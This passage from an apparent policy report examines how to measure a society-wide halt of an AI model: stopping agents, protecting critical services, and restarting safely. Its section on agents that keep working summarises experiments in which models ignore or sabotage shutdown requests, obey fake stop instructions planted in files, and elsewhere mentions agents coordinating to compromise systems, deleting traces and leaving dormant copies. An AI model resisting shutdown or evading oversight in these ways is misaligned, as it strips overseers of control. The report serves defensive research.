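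AI agents could label their actions in the same way. When the halt begins, each bank, email service or other system that carries out agents' requests would list the unfinished requests, with the agent and model behind each, and then record what happened to them. Suppose Harrow's agents have 50,000 unfinished actions when the order arrives. An hour later, operators have cancelled 38,000, 9,000 have gone through, and nobody can find out what happened to the remaining 3,000. The results should report the untraced actions separately, since counting them as cancelled would be a guess. A second count a month later would detect some of the scheduled programs.

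Cancelling everything would be a mistake. An agent's order for a patient's medicine, for example, may be correct, urgent and unrelated to the danger that led to the halt. The phrase "any or all" in the trading rule sensibly lets the firm choose what to cancel.

An agent can also keep working by switching models. If Harrow stops responding to the wholesaler's purchasing program, and the program is set to try Tiller, the invented open-weight rival, the purchasing continues. Perez warns that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. Switching models is probably the most common way this would happen, because many companies choose a backup model so that an outage won't interrupt their work. An order that names only Harrow has still met its stated goal, but if the danger lies in what the agents are doing, officials need a separate count of how many are still active, whatever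 model they use.

### Agents that keep working after being told to stop

Some halts begin by asking the agent itself to stop, perhaps so that it can save its work first. Across several experiments, whether agents obeyed depended heavily on the model and on how the request was delivered.

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a harmless job, checking a server's health, and sent a halt notice after their first or second command. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, did not stop in any of their 40 trials. In half of those trials, the notice appeared among the results of the agent's own command, and the agents never mentioned it. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the conversation, and all 20 agents acknowledged it but finished the job anyway. Counting acknowledgements would have given that halt a score of 100%, even though the commands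 the agents ran afterwards showed that none had stopped.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better on the same task, stopping in 16 of 20 trials. In a later experiment with six models, agents stopped when asked in 28 of 120 trials and took 195 further actions in total. Munirathinam then added a small program outside the agent that watched for the halt notice and cut the agent off. It worked in all 120 trials. He points out that the program was bound to work once it received the notice, so the result mainly shows that the engineering worked. The program would not stop an agent running somewhere the operator doesn't control.

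Most of those models are now old. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer ones. They took recordings of agents doing programming work, cut each recording at a random point, inserted a request to shut down and asked a model what it would do next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or check the digital signature on the request. Combining 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six wordings of the request, ten cutting points and seven models gave 63,000 tests.

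The models disobeyed in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another (Terminal-Bench 2), and 1.4% on recordings of real developers at work. Some disobeyed even after confirming that the request was genuine. A common explanation was that the task took priority. When one request warned that the budget was nearly spent, the Chinese model Kimi K3 replied that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On the two sets of programming tasks, most of the disobedient models issued the next command without refusing or asking for a delay, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

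The researchers also ran tests without the signature check, and tests in which they hid a fake shutdown request in a file that the agent had to read. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Disobeyed a genuine request, with signature check | Disobeyed a genuine request, without it | Stopped for a fake request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
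| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5 obeyed every genuine request when it could check the signature, but ignored nearly a quarter when it couldn't. It also obeyed only one fake request, so its behaviour looks more like caution about unverified requests than resistance to being stopped. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed genuine requests in both conditions, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, so anyone who can insert a sentence into a file could stop it. The tests with fakes had no signature check, so they don't show that signatures would solve this problem.

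Researchers disagree about how worrying this disobedience is. In an earlier experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, summarised by Munirathinam, some models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their task, one of them in up to 97% of trials even when told to allow the shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve other models in that experiment could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It accepts that some leading systems resist in some situations, but questions whether this is enough to predict that future systems will resist when the result would be catastrophic. That is a fair objection to the forecast, but an examiner checking a halt has a narrower concern, because even a 1% disobedience rate would leave 1,000 of every 100,000 agents working, whatever the reason.

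The tests also can't show that a real agent would be shut down. Biyani and colleagues blocked the models' proposed commands in the two sets of programming tasks, and they note that a model choosing to stop in its reply doesn't prove that a process has shut down for good. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send the request to stop would score as fully obedient. The researchers' recordings covered only software work, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

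For these reasons, the operator should measure from outside the agent, by counting what the model's servers produce and what the agent's tools carry out, and should ignore the agent's own account of whether it has stopped. The halt should also come from outside the agent. If the operator gives Harrow's agents five minutes to save their work and then stops the model, even an agent that ignored the request can no longer plan its next step. Shutdown tests are still useful for estimating how much work agents will do in those five minutes.

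### Harmless work stopped by mistake

Cutting the power to a whole city would stop a very high share of the targeted AI use there, but it would also stop use that nobody meant to stop. An evaluation of a shutdown therefore needs a second score that measures how much untargeted use stopped.

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, measure both how many malicious agents stop and how much harmless work is lost. They placed text on web pages to make malicious agents stop, then tested the same text on agents doing 250 harmless tasks. Without the text, the harmless agents completed 79% of their tasks. The text with the best balance stopped 50% of malicious agents but cut harmless success to 22%. Dividing the loss by the gain (57 ÷ 50) gives what they call the "cost per kill", about 1.13 points of harmless success lost for each point of malicious agents stopped. Another text would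 have ranked first if only stopped malicious agents counted, at 53%, but it left almost no harmless agent able to finish.

The ratio understates how much harmless work would be lost in practice, because harmless agents vastly outnumber malicious ones. If 100 of 100,000 agents were malicious, the text with the best balance would stop about 50 of them and spoil the work of roughly 56,600 harmless ones. The results should therefore include the number of harmless tasks lost as well as the ratio.

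For a halt, the examiner can use the same calculation as for the share stopped to measure how much use outside the order was lost. Suppose cloud A runs Harrow and Tiller on the same machines and can't separate them quickly, so it shuts both down for three hours. If Tiller normally answers 12 million requests an hour there, up to 36 million harmless requests fail. Some of those users will go to another host, so the examiner should compare Tiller's total use across all hosts with its usual level and count only the shortfall.

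The June withdrawal of Fable 5 would do badly on this second score. The order didn't cover Americans, but they lost access too, so the share of harmless use stopped by mistake was probably close to 100%.

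## Measuring whether critical services keep running

Counting lost requests gives a failed emergency call the same weight as a failed holiday itinerary, but the people who decide on a halt will care more about the emergency call. Even if the controls work perfectly, the halt will fail if these people never order it or end it too early. They may never order it if they expect it to close operating theatres. If they do order it and hospitals start reporting deaths on the second day, they may turn the model back on before anyone has found the fault.

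Working fallbacks could let an official order a halt on much weaker evidence. Suppose Harrow, the invented model, may be about to do something that would kill 10,000 people. Halting it would prevent this but would kill 200 people, because hospitals and dispatchers would lose their tools. An official who counts only deaths should order the halt if the chance that the danger is real is above 200 ÷ 10,000, or 2%. If working fallbacks cut the deaths from the halt to 20, the threshold falls to 0.2%. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. He has no record of past decisions to prove it, but it would be surprising if he were wrong.

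Financial regulators already see a shutdown as a hazard in itself. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, says a Bank of England committee believes that shutting down a shared service as a precaution could disrupt several firms at once. The disruption can then spread, because an outage in payment and settlement systems can leave firms short of cash, as Liz Oakes explained in a speech published by the Bank.

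### Finding out which services depend on the model

Measurement starts with a short list of services that people can't do without, such as ambulance dispatch, hospital pharmacies and card payments. British banks and insurers already have to draw up such lists. *Operational resilience* (2022), guidance from their supervisor, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, tells them to list services with an identifiable outside user and then trace the whole chain of activities behind each one. If a bank can't execute a trade until its risk department clears it, the chain includes that clearance, even though customers don't see it.

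A critical service can easily find its dependence on Harrow when it pays for Harrow directly, but it may also depend on Harrow through its suppliers. For example, a hospital might buy appointment software from one company, which buys transcription from another, which runs Harrow through cloud B. Harrow would not appear on the hospital's invoices. The hospital's engineers could block Harrow's internet addresses on a test copy of their systems and see what breaks, but this test would miss the transcription, because those requests go out from the supplier's servers. Each supplier therefore has to run the same test on its own systems and report the result.

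The Prudential Regulation Authority wants firms to map people, processes, buildings, information and technology, to include their suppliers' subcontractors, and to update the map at least once a year. *One year in*, a summary by the software vendor Decision Focus of a Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) review, says firms tend to document IT systems and give too little weight to everything else. That would be a serious gap in a map of AI use, because a pharmacist who checks doses with Harrow on her own phone won't appear in any IT inventory. An anonymous staff survey is probably the best way to find out about her.

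Even banks are still working to make the AI supply chain more transparent. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February describe an effort that covers hardware, cloud services, data and the underlying models. The June minutes warn that trouble could spread between firms within minutes of an outage at a provider.

### Setting the outage tolerance

The banking rules call the outage tolerance an "impact tolerance" and define it as "the maximum tolerable level of disruption to an important business service". It must include a length of time. To set it, a firm can assume the service has stopped and ask how bad the effects would be after an hour, a day or five days, until it reaches the point where further disruption would threaten the firm, its policyholders or the financial system. The firm ignores the cause of the disruption and how likely it is, so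 the method is well suited to an AI halt, for which nobody has a good estimate of the likelihood.

The limit has to hold at peak times too, and the firm may add a minimum level of service, such as a percentage of normal capacity. A service that is running but produces unreliable results is outside its tolerance. By that standard, a hospital pharmacy that switched to its fallback in two minutes and then sent out wrong doses would fail. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that suspending a service can sometimes do less harm than continuing it.

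The limit on how long a service can be down depends on whose harm counts. In one of the regulator's examples, a firm that holds securities for investors judges that an outage would harm its customers after six hours and threaten its own survival after eight. If it plans to restore service within six hours, it meets both limits. A hospital that considered only its own finances would set a far longer limit than its patients could bear.

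The rules gave firms until 31 March 2025 to be able to stay within their tolerances. According to the FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026), many would still find this difficult a year later in a severe cyber attack or a significant outage at a supplier. This is the regulator's interpretation of firms' self-assessments, but it suggests that many would also struggle during an AI halt, which for a bank would be a significant outage at a supplier. The rest of the economy, most of which never had such a deadline, is unlikely to be better prepared.

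The Prudential Regulation Authority doesn't expect firms to stay within tolerance when conditions are worse than "severe but plausible". For example, it says some firms would fail to do so if power, transport or telecommunications were lost. A bank could argue that losing every advanced AI model at once is just as extreme. It should still test that scenario, because the regulator wants firms to include scenarios in which they expect to exceed their tolerance.

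### Trying the fallback under realistic load

Many fallback plans have only been discussed in meetings. The FCA's *Operational resilience* guidance tells firms to move on from desk exercises to tests that produce data, such as switching to the backup system. A service can start cautiously by running the fallback alongside Harrow on the same cases while acting only on Harrow's answers. If that goes well, it can switch to the fallback for one shift, with Harrow on standby.

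Suppose the invented ambulance dispatch centre from earlier has trained the staff on each shift to use the paper cards, so it no longer waits 45 minutes for extra people. The centre tests the staff twice without warning. During each test, Harrow sorts the real calls while a second team sorts the same calls by hand, and senior clinicians check the priorities afterwards.

| Measure | Needed | Quiet Tuesday morning | Busy Saturday night |
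|---|---|---|---|
| Time to switch | 20 minutes | 14 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Calls sorted per hour | 90 at peak | All 40 that came in | 84 |
| Calls given the wrong priority | 3% at most | 2% | 5% |
| How long staff can keep going | 9 days | Not estimated | About 3 days |

The centre would have declared the fallback a success if it had tested only on Tuesday. Saturday's results show that it fails on every measure except switching time. The last row is an estimate based on staff rosters and on how fast errors rose during the shift, because nobody would run an ambulance service on cards for nine days just to test it. Harrow's engineers needed nine days for a safe restart in the first example, so even if the first night went perfectly, nobody would be fit to sort the calls for the last six days.

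The dispatch centre is one of 20 critical services in an invented city, all of which depend on Harrow.

| Stage reached | Services | Share of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Has a fallback on paper | 14 | 70% |
| Has tried it under realistic load | 11 | 55% |
| Met its tolerance | 9 | 45% |
| Met its tolerance without another advanced model | 6 | 30% |

Demonstrated continuity is 45% (nine of 20 services) if only Harrow stops. It drops to 30% if every advanced model stops, because three of those nine services switch to Tiller, the invented rival model. A mayor could truthfully announce that 82% of the tested fallbacks worked (nine of 11), but that figure excludes the nine services that haven't tested one.

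If the three services with an untried fallback all turned out to be fine, the first figure would rise to 60% and the second to 45%. The city should not count them before they have tried their fallbacks, because two of the 11 services that did try fell short. It should also give officials the names of the services along with the percentages, because the 45% could include the parking office but not the ambulances.

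Even the 45% assumes that fallbacks that work one at a time will also work when used together. The three services tested Tiller on ordinary days, when it was answering 30 million requests an hour. If a quarter of Harrow's 100 million hourly requests moved to Tiller during a halt, its load would rise to 55 million an hour, and it might slow down or fail. The services could pay Tiller's hosts to reserve capacity for them, then repeat the test while the hosts simulate the extra traffic. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* makes the general point that a system of resilient firms may not itself be resilient, partly because the firms can share the same weaknesses.

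### What accidental outages have shown

AI services fail often enough for their outages to provide some evidence. Anthropic publishes notices of its outages, such as *Elevated errors across many models* (2025), and outage trackers keep copies, such as Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026) and IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). These are six of the incidents.

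| Date | Claude models affected | Length | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2025 | All except Sonnet 4.0 | 1 hour 5 minutes | Anthropic |
| 3 March 2026 | Opus 4.6, on and off | About 7.5 hours | IsDown |
| 6 May 2026 | Several | 1 hour 22 minutes | Anthropic |
| 29 July 2026 | Several | 2 hours 46 minutes | Pulsetic |
| 24 August 2026 | Several, including Opus 5 and Fable 5 | 3 hours 24 minutes | Pulsetic |
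| 3 September 2026 | Seven, including the newest | 2 hours 57 minutes | Pulsetic |

The lengths are approximate because most measure how long the notice stayed open. On 24 August, for example, users saw errors for 2 hours 46 minutes, starting 16 minutes before the notice appeared. The bigger limitation is that all six incidents ended within a working day. They can test whether a service switches to its fallback in time, but they provide almost no evidence of whether its staff could keep going for nine days, or for the 19 days the public went without Fable 5 in June.

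The Claude outage of 3 September is the most useful because ChatGPT and Grok had trouble the same morning. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down at once (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*). Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* that people working with AI coding agents had no obvious alternative because all three had failed.

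That headline, which means "three hours without ChatGPT, Claude and Grok", is a little too strong. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI traced ChatGPT's first failure to a routing error and fixed it in about 34 minutes, although a second spell of errors followed. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (Schoon, 2026) noted that Google never reported an official Gemini outage, despite a spike in complaints. Anyone who already had a Gemini account could probably have carried on, so this was a short and partial rehearsal for losing every advanced model.

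SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners", while Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure issue. Constantin (2026) had reported in June, in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, that SpaceX had rented a data centre called Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Nobody has confirmed that the Memphis failure took Claude down, and the three companies may have had separate problems. Even so, the rental is reason enough for a hospital that uses Claude with Grok as its backup to ask which data centres each one runs in.

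The effect of these outages on people's work is much harder to measure. In *Global AI Blackout*, Tiwari (2026) counted more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India. These figures include only people who complained, and they don't distinguish nurses from students. A hospital could get a better figure from its own records. Suppose its referrals office normally processes 50 letters an hour with Harrow but only 30 during an outage, while a similar office that doesn't use AI drops from 48 to 46. The outage then reduced output by about 18 letters an hour, not 20, because both offices might have processed two fewer anyway. Hospitals could agree on this method now and apply it to the next outage at almost no cost.

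General technology outages need a separate column from AI outages. The FCA lists the 2025 failures at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare as severe but plausible events that firms should plan for. Such failures can take down websites, storage and networks, which an AI halt would normally leave running, so adding their damage to the AI column would overstate the harm from a halt. These outages are still a good test of whether a fallback depends on the same cloud as the model it replaces.

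### Switching to an older, weaker model

Under one proposal, developers would keep an older, less capable model ready and send critical customers' requests to it when they halt the new one. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a sudden shutdown could interrupt business at any firm that can't switch immediately to another model.

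Switching to an older, weaker model can leave the surrounding software much the same, so the switch could take seconds and staff can keep their routines. Sorting referral letters doesn't require the best model. The older model is also less likely to be capable of whatever alarmed the officials, and engineers have had longer to learn its faults. If the switch works, officials can halt the new model early, on weak evidence, without much fear of hurting patients.

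The main objection is that the old model may fail along with the new one. According to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), the errors on 3 September affected Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 as well as the newest models. Schoon reported that Opus 4.8, the recommended replacement for Fable 5 in June, was one of two models still down after most of the others had recovered. In the September 2025 outage, an old model, Sonnet 3.5, was the last to recover.

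But the same records also contain evidence for the other side, because some weaker models stayed up or nearly did. IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) shows that this smaller model had trouble for only 22 minutes on 3 September, and Sonnet 4.0 was unaffected by the 2025 outage. A model's age, though, was a poor guide to whether it would stay up.

These were accidents, whereas a halt order that names one model would leave the servers working for the others. But the older model would still go down if officials had to disconnect the whole data centre. It might also have the dangerous ability that prompted the halt, as Anthropic found with several models weaker than Fable 5. The order may also cover the older model. The order for Harrow covers two older versions, so a hospital that planned to fall back on either one would have no fallback.

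A safer choice would be a small model from a different developer, running in another building or on the hospital's own machines, and too weak to fall under the order. The hospital could try it on last month's real cases and check the results against its minimum service level. If the three services that now rely on Tiller did this and met their tolerances, the city's demonstrated continuity with every advanced model stopped would rise from 30% to 45%.

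### Whether staff can still do the work by hand

Paper cards work only if somebody remembers how to use them. Gruetzemacher describes a gradual loss of control in which people come to depend on AI over years and lose their own competence, but he doesn't measure how fast that happens. A service can measure how fast its own staff lose competence by repeating the same kind of drill, at the same difficulty, every six months.

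It should report error rates for experienced and new staff separately. Suppose that dispatchers working by hand give 3% of calls the wrong priority when the centre adopts Harrow. Two years later, the same dispatchers get 5% wrong by hand, and recruits who have always had Harrow get 9% wrong. If each group sorts half the calls, the centre's error rate is 7%. The experienced staff have lost some skill, but the larger problem is that the recruits never learned it. Restoring the experienced staff to 3% would lower the centre's rate only to 6%, while training the recruits to 5% would lower it to 5%.

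Regular practice would probably help, but how much is enough should be tested. A health service with 30 dispatch centres could randomly choose 15 to sort calls by hand for one quiet hour a week, with Harrow checking for dangerous mistakes, and compare them with the other 15 in an unannounced drill a year later. If the centres that practised did no better, the service would need longer practice sessions or sessions at busier times.

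## Measuring the return to safe operation

Pressure to turn the model back on starts almost at once, because staff get tired and customers get impatient even when the fallbacks work well. The technical clock measures the time until the model could run again, with working machines that hold the weights. The evidence clock measures the time until someone entitled to decide has good evidence that the model should run again. For Harrow, the invented model, the technical clock stops after an hour and the evidence clock after nine days.

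Comparing the actual restart with both clocks shows whether people restarted too early or too late. If Harrow comes back on day four, somebody restarted it five days too early. If it comes back on day 20, the last 11 days went on something other than safety work, perhaps a legal dispute.

A restart time can therefore be too short or too long. In July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests too early. Gruetzemacher explains that operators who relax a containment measure before removing the threat recreate the conditions that made it necessary. But Harrow's ambulance dispatchers can work from paper cards for only about three days, so each day of delay after that puts patients at risk.

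### From preserved evidence to a checked repair

| Step | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | Share of expected log records intact, and the longest gap |
| Find the cause | Time until engineers can reproduce the fault on an isolated copy |
| Repair it | Time from finding the cause to a repair that is ready to test |
| Check the repair independently | Time to a validated fix, and share of outside testers' attempts that still set off the fault |
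| Restore in stages | Share of users back at each stage, and hours spent there |
| Watch for recurrence | Recurrences per million requests, and time to notice one |
| Halt again if necessary | Number of repeat halts, and how long each took |

Operators have to start saving data during the halt, because cutting the power erases a computer's working memory. They need to save the weights, the logs and the state of the system, including queued tasks, permissions and any notes that agents wrote for themselves. They can check the weights by comparing hashes, but checking the logs requires a second, independent count of the agents' actions. Suppose a network gateway counted 2 million actions by Harrow's agents on the last day, and the logs contain 1.96 million. The logs are 98% complete, but the missing 40,000 records could all come from the hour when the trouble began, and an agent that deleted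 its own traces would leave that kind of gap. Operators should therefore keep the saved copy on a machine that no agent can alter.

Investigators can test a suspected cause by setting off the fault on an isolated copy, removing the cause and checking that the fault disappears. This is a better standard than a plausible story, which investigators under pressure may settle for. Suppose replaying the incident sets off Harrow's fault in 18 of 20 runs before the repair and in none of 20 afterwards. The repair has clearly had an effect, but by Carter and Woolson's formula, 20 clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The engineers need far more clean runs, and the runs need to vary, because replaying one recording 300 times tests only one version of the problem.

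Someone other than the engineers who wrote the repair should run those tests, as Commerce Department researchers did for Fable 5, and should include cases the engineers never saw. The evidence clock stops when the testers report their results, even if the engineers were confident earlier.

Clean runs are much weaker evidence if the model was deliberately working against its controllers, because it might recognise the test and behave. Gruetzemacher also warns that such a system could leave dormant copies on other devices and restart once people relax the containment. Repairing Harrow on the developer's machines would not remove a copy elsewhere. Somebody has to search for copies before the restart, and the decision-maker should know how much of the inventory the search covered.

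### Bringing users back in stages

Suppose Harrow's fault appeared about once in 10 million requests before the halt. If the repair has failed, operators need to watch about 30 million requests to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault again. The table shows how long that takes when they restore different shares of Harrow's normal traffic, which is 100 million requests an hour. The last column assumes that staff need 90 minutes to notice a recurrence and stop the model. All the figures are invented.

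| Share of traffic restored | Time to reach 30 million requests | Further failures expected before the second halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 hours | 0.15 |
| 10% | 3 hours | 1.5 |
| 50% | 36 minutes | 7.5 |
| 100% | 18 minutes | 15 |

Restoring everyone at once would test the repair in 18 minutes, but if the repair hadn't worked, Harrow would probably fail another 15 times before anyone could stop it. Restoring only 1% would make the test take more than a day, but if Harrow failed, a second halt would probably come before the next failure.

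However, a small stage can miss faults that occur only when many agents interact. According to Perez, some 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate in July, and 700 of them compromised Hugging Face's systems. A stage that brought back one per cent of those 1,200 would have included only 12 agents, which might have been too few to organise anything. At least one stage should therefore bring back a complete group of agents that normally work together, preferably without internet access.

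Deciding who should return first is also hard. The dispatch centre needs Harrow more than a holiday company does, but it would also suffer more if the repair failed. One compromise is to restore Harrow at the centre early but have it only suggest priorities, while the dispatchers keep making the decisions. This won't give exhausted staff much rest, but it would let a smaller team check more calls.

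The operators who carried out the first halt have to stay on call through every stage. They could deliberately halt the 1% group once and time how long it takes, to test whether the controls still work after the repair while interrupting few people. When they publish the number of repeat halts, they should give the stage and reason for each. A false alarm at the 1% stage is a minor mistake. Having no repeat halts is a good result only if someone was monitoring for problems that would require one.

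### What a developer can rehearse on an isolated copy

A developer can practise much of the restart on machines with no connection to customers or the internet. Engineers start by loading weights from an offline store and comparing their hash with one recorded before the incident. This protects against tampering but doesn't help if the fault was in the weights all along. In that case, the developer has to retrain the model or add a new safeguard.

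Next, they replace every password and key, and then try all the old ones. None of the old ones should still work. They should also count the programs that stop working because somebody wrote an old key into them, since each one will delay the real restart.

Old instructions are easier to overlook. A queue may still contain the tasks that caused the emergency, and an agent may read its saved notes and resume what it was doing. To test for this, examiners can plant 1,000 harmless marked tasks, such as adding a line to a file, before the practice halt. They would spread these across the queues, agents' notes and the lists of failed requests that customers' software retries. If four of the 1,000 run after the restart, all from one customer's retry list, the engineers know what to fix. In a real incident, they should copy the queues for investigators before clearing them, and ask customers to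 resubmit anything they still need, such as an order for medicine.

Returning users can then overload the service. If Harrow is off for nine days, it misses 21.6 billion requests. Suppose customers still want answers to 5% of those, or 1.08 billion, and Harrow's machines can handle 130 million requests an hour. Normal traffic takes up 100 million of that, which leaves 30 million an hour for the backlog, so clearing it takes 36 hours. Engineers can replay recorded traffic at high speed on the isolated copy to see whether it slows down or crashes. But faults in the equipment that divides traffic between data centres may not show up on a small copy.

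These rehearsals mostly measure how long the technical work takes. Examiners can also plant a fault and time the investigation, but the measured time will probably be too short because the investigators know there is a fault and that someone expects them to find it.

### How grid operators test a restart

Power companies have to be able to restart a grid after a total blackout, but they can't black out a country to practise. Most power stations need outside electricity to run their pumps and controls, so operators begin with a few "blackstart" units that can start without it. They use these units to power a line to a larger station, then reconnect customers in blocks to keep supply and demand balanced, because demand can jump after a long outage when fridges and heaters all switch on together.

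The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for grids in the United States and much of Canada, sets separate requirements for equipment, plans and staff in its standard EOP-005. Each blackstart unit must be tested at least once every three years to show that it can start without power from the grid and energise a busbar, the conductor that connects it to the lines. At least every five years, the transmission operator must verify that its restoration plan would work, using tests, simulations or analysis of real events. Control-room staff must train in restoration every year. Under a companion standard, EOP-006, regional coordinators must run two restoration drills, exercises or simulations a year.

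Britain's Electricity System Restoration Standard calls for the ability, by 31 December 2026, to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all of it within five days. An AI regulator could write a technical restart target in the same form.

The blackstart test has a useful equivalent for AI. Harrow's engineers may depend on Harrow to read logs and write code, just as a power station depends on the grid to restart. They should practise an investigation and a restart without help from Harrow or any other model that the same order would stop. Planners need to know before a real halt if the work would take three times as long.

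The NERC standard also lets the tester affirm that a unit is capable of energising a busbar if it can't do so during the test, for example by checking the control circuit that closes the breaker. This is reasonable engineering, but it checks only one component, and an AI auditor who accepts something similar should record it as a component check.

The comparison fails mainly because grid operators can restore power before they fully understand the failure, since nobody suspects the electricity itself of being dangerous. Spain and Portugal had nearly all their power back by the morning after the blackout of 28 April 2025, while ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its factual report on the causes that October. Restarting a suspect AI model five months before the investigators reported would defeat the purpose of halting it. Grid operators can also see at once whether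 a restart is going well, because frequency and voltage drift when supply and demand don't match. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI model is safe. An AI restart test also goes out of date much sooner, because a developer may replace its model several times in a year, while a blackstart unit may change little in three.

### Who may end a halt, and when

Laws so far give little guidance on the return to safe operation. Of the forty laws, standards and policies that Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specifies what operators must preserve or when they may resume operation.

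The two main American bills take opposite approaches. By late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and the FRONTIER Act's revised outline had no bill text yet, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The table compares the July House draft of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) with the AI Kill Switch Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
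|---|---|---|
| Automatic end | After 45 days at most for a provisional order, and 90 for a final one unless renewed | None |
| Conditions for lifting the order | The order must state them, and the Commerce Secretary must lift it once the company meets them | None |
| Company's request | It may apply to have the order lifted, with an answer due within 14 days | It may seek reconsideration within 48 hours of the order, with an answer due within five days |
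| If the Secretary doesn't answer | The order stays until it lapses | Silence counts as refusal |
| Evidence to preserve | None specified | Weights and telemetry |
| Independent check of the repair | Not required | Not required |

Suppose the government halts Harrow under the Kill Switch Act. The developer must ask for reconsideration by day two and gets an answer by day seven, with no reply counting as a refusal. The developer finishes its repair on day nine. It can still ask a court to review the order, but the bill gives it no procedure for showing the Secretary of Homeland Security that the repair works. The Secretary could presumably lift the order anyway, and the requirement that an order be proportionate might justify a time limit, but a company shouldn't have to rely on either.

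Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could apply on day nine and have an answer by day 23. The bill also lets the Secretary lift an order in part, which suits a staged return. This is the better procedure, although it has two weaknesses.

An order can lapse before anyone has repaired the model. If finding Harrow's fault took 60 days, a provisional order would end by day 45, before the fault was found, unless the Secretary had made a formal finding of imminent catastrophic risk and issued a final order. A lapsed order would be hard to replace, because a second provisional order against the same use requires materially different facts. Expiry dates protect companies from a government that forgets about them or holds a grudge. A deadline that forced the Secretary to publish a decision and the evidence for it would give much of that protection without allowing the model back on by default.

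The conditions for lifting an order are also written on its first day, when investigators may not yet know the cause. If an order required Harrow to block one hacking technique, and investigators later found a deeper fault, the Secretary would still have to lift the order once Harrow blocked the technique. The Secretary could probably amend the conditions or issue a new order, but the bill should make that explicit. It should also specify who must prove that a repair works. The Secretary bears the burden of proof at a hearing on a provisional order, but the bill assigns no burden when a company applies to have an order lifted.

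Either law could also obstruct the repair. A FRONTIER Act order can apply to internal use and covers modified versions by default, so an order against the faulty Harrow would also cover the repaired version. A Kill Switch Act order could stop all inference. Engineers can't reproduce a fault or test a repair without running the model, so a halt order should exempt work on an isolated copy and name the people allowed to do it.

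## Drawing conclusions from partial tests

A partial test exercises some of the steps, surfaces or users of a halt, but not all of them at once. Examples are practising a restart on an isolated copy and sorting ambulance calls on paper cards. Almost all the evidence about a society-wide halt will have to come from partial tests, because the only complete test is a society-wide halt itself. It is hard to judge how much a good result on one part should raise confidence in the whole.

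### Seven tests in order of disruption

The least disruptive test is to read the documents. An examiner checks the inventory, contracts and escalation plan for Harrow, the invented model, and looks for gaps, such as a cloud provider with no duty desk or a hospital whose fallback runs on Harrow itself. Reading can prove that a plan is bad, but not that it would work. Some material of this kind is already public in California. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

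In a discussion exercise, the people named in the plan talk through an invented emergency. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a programme in which one team attacks and another defends, with scenarios such as a tampered training pipeline or a sudden jump in AI ability at several companies. Examiners would measure how long the defenders take to assess the problem and how long an intruder stays in the system, and record which remedies people adopt. These exercises can reveal disagreements about who decides, but a participant can say they would phone cloud B without having the right number.

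A drill order that operators acknowledge but don't carry out checks the number. A government can also send it to every operator in the country at once, because it doesn't shut anything down. That would expose jammed phone lines and an overloaded login page, which examiners would miss if they contacted one operator a day.

Stopping an isolated copy shows whether the command works at all. Biyani and colleagues recommend that developers test agents for shutdown resistance before releasing them, and an isolated copy is a good place to do this.

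Stopping one region or customer group is the first test that real users notice. The examiners should choose the region at random, since an operator would probably offer the one with its best engineers. Google's engineers have long broken their own systems on purpose to see how they fail. Google's *Emergency Response* reports that most of these tests go roughly as planned and reveal some weaknesses and hidden dependencies.

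Operators can also rotate such stops over a year. If Harrow runs in 12 regions of equal size, for example, they could stop a different one for 20 minutes each month without announcing the day. Google has done something similar with Chubby, an internal service that many of its other programs rely on. If accidents haven't pushed Chubby's availability below its target in a given quarter, engineers take it down deliberately, which exposes programs whose owners had assumed it would never fail.

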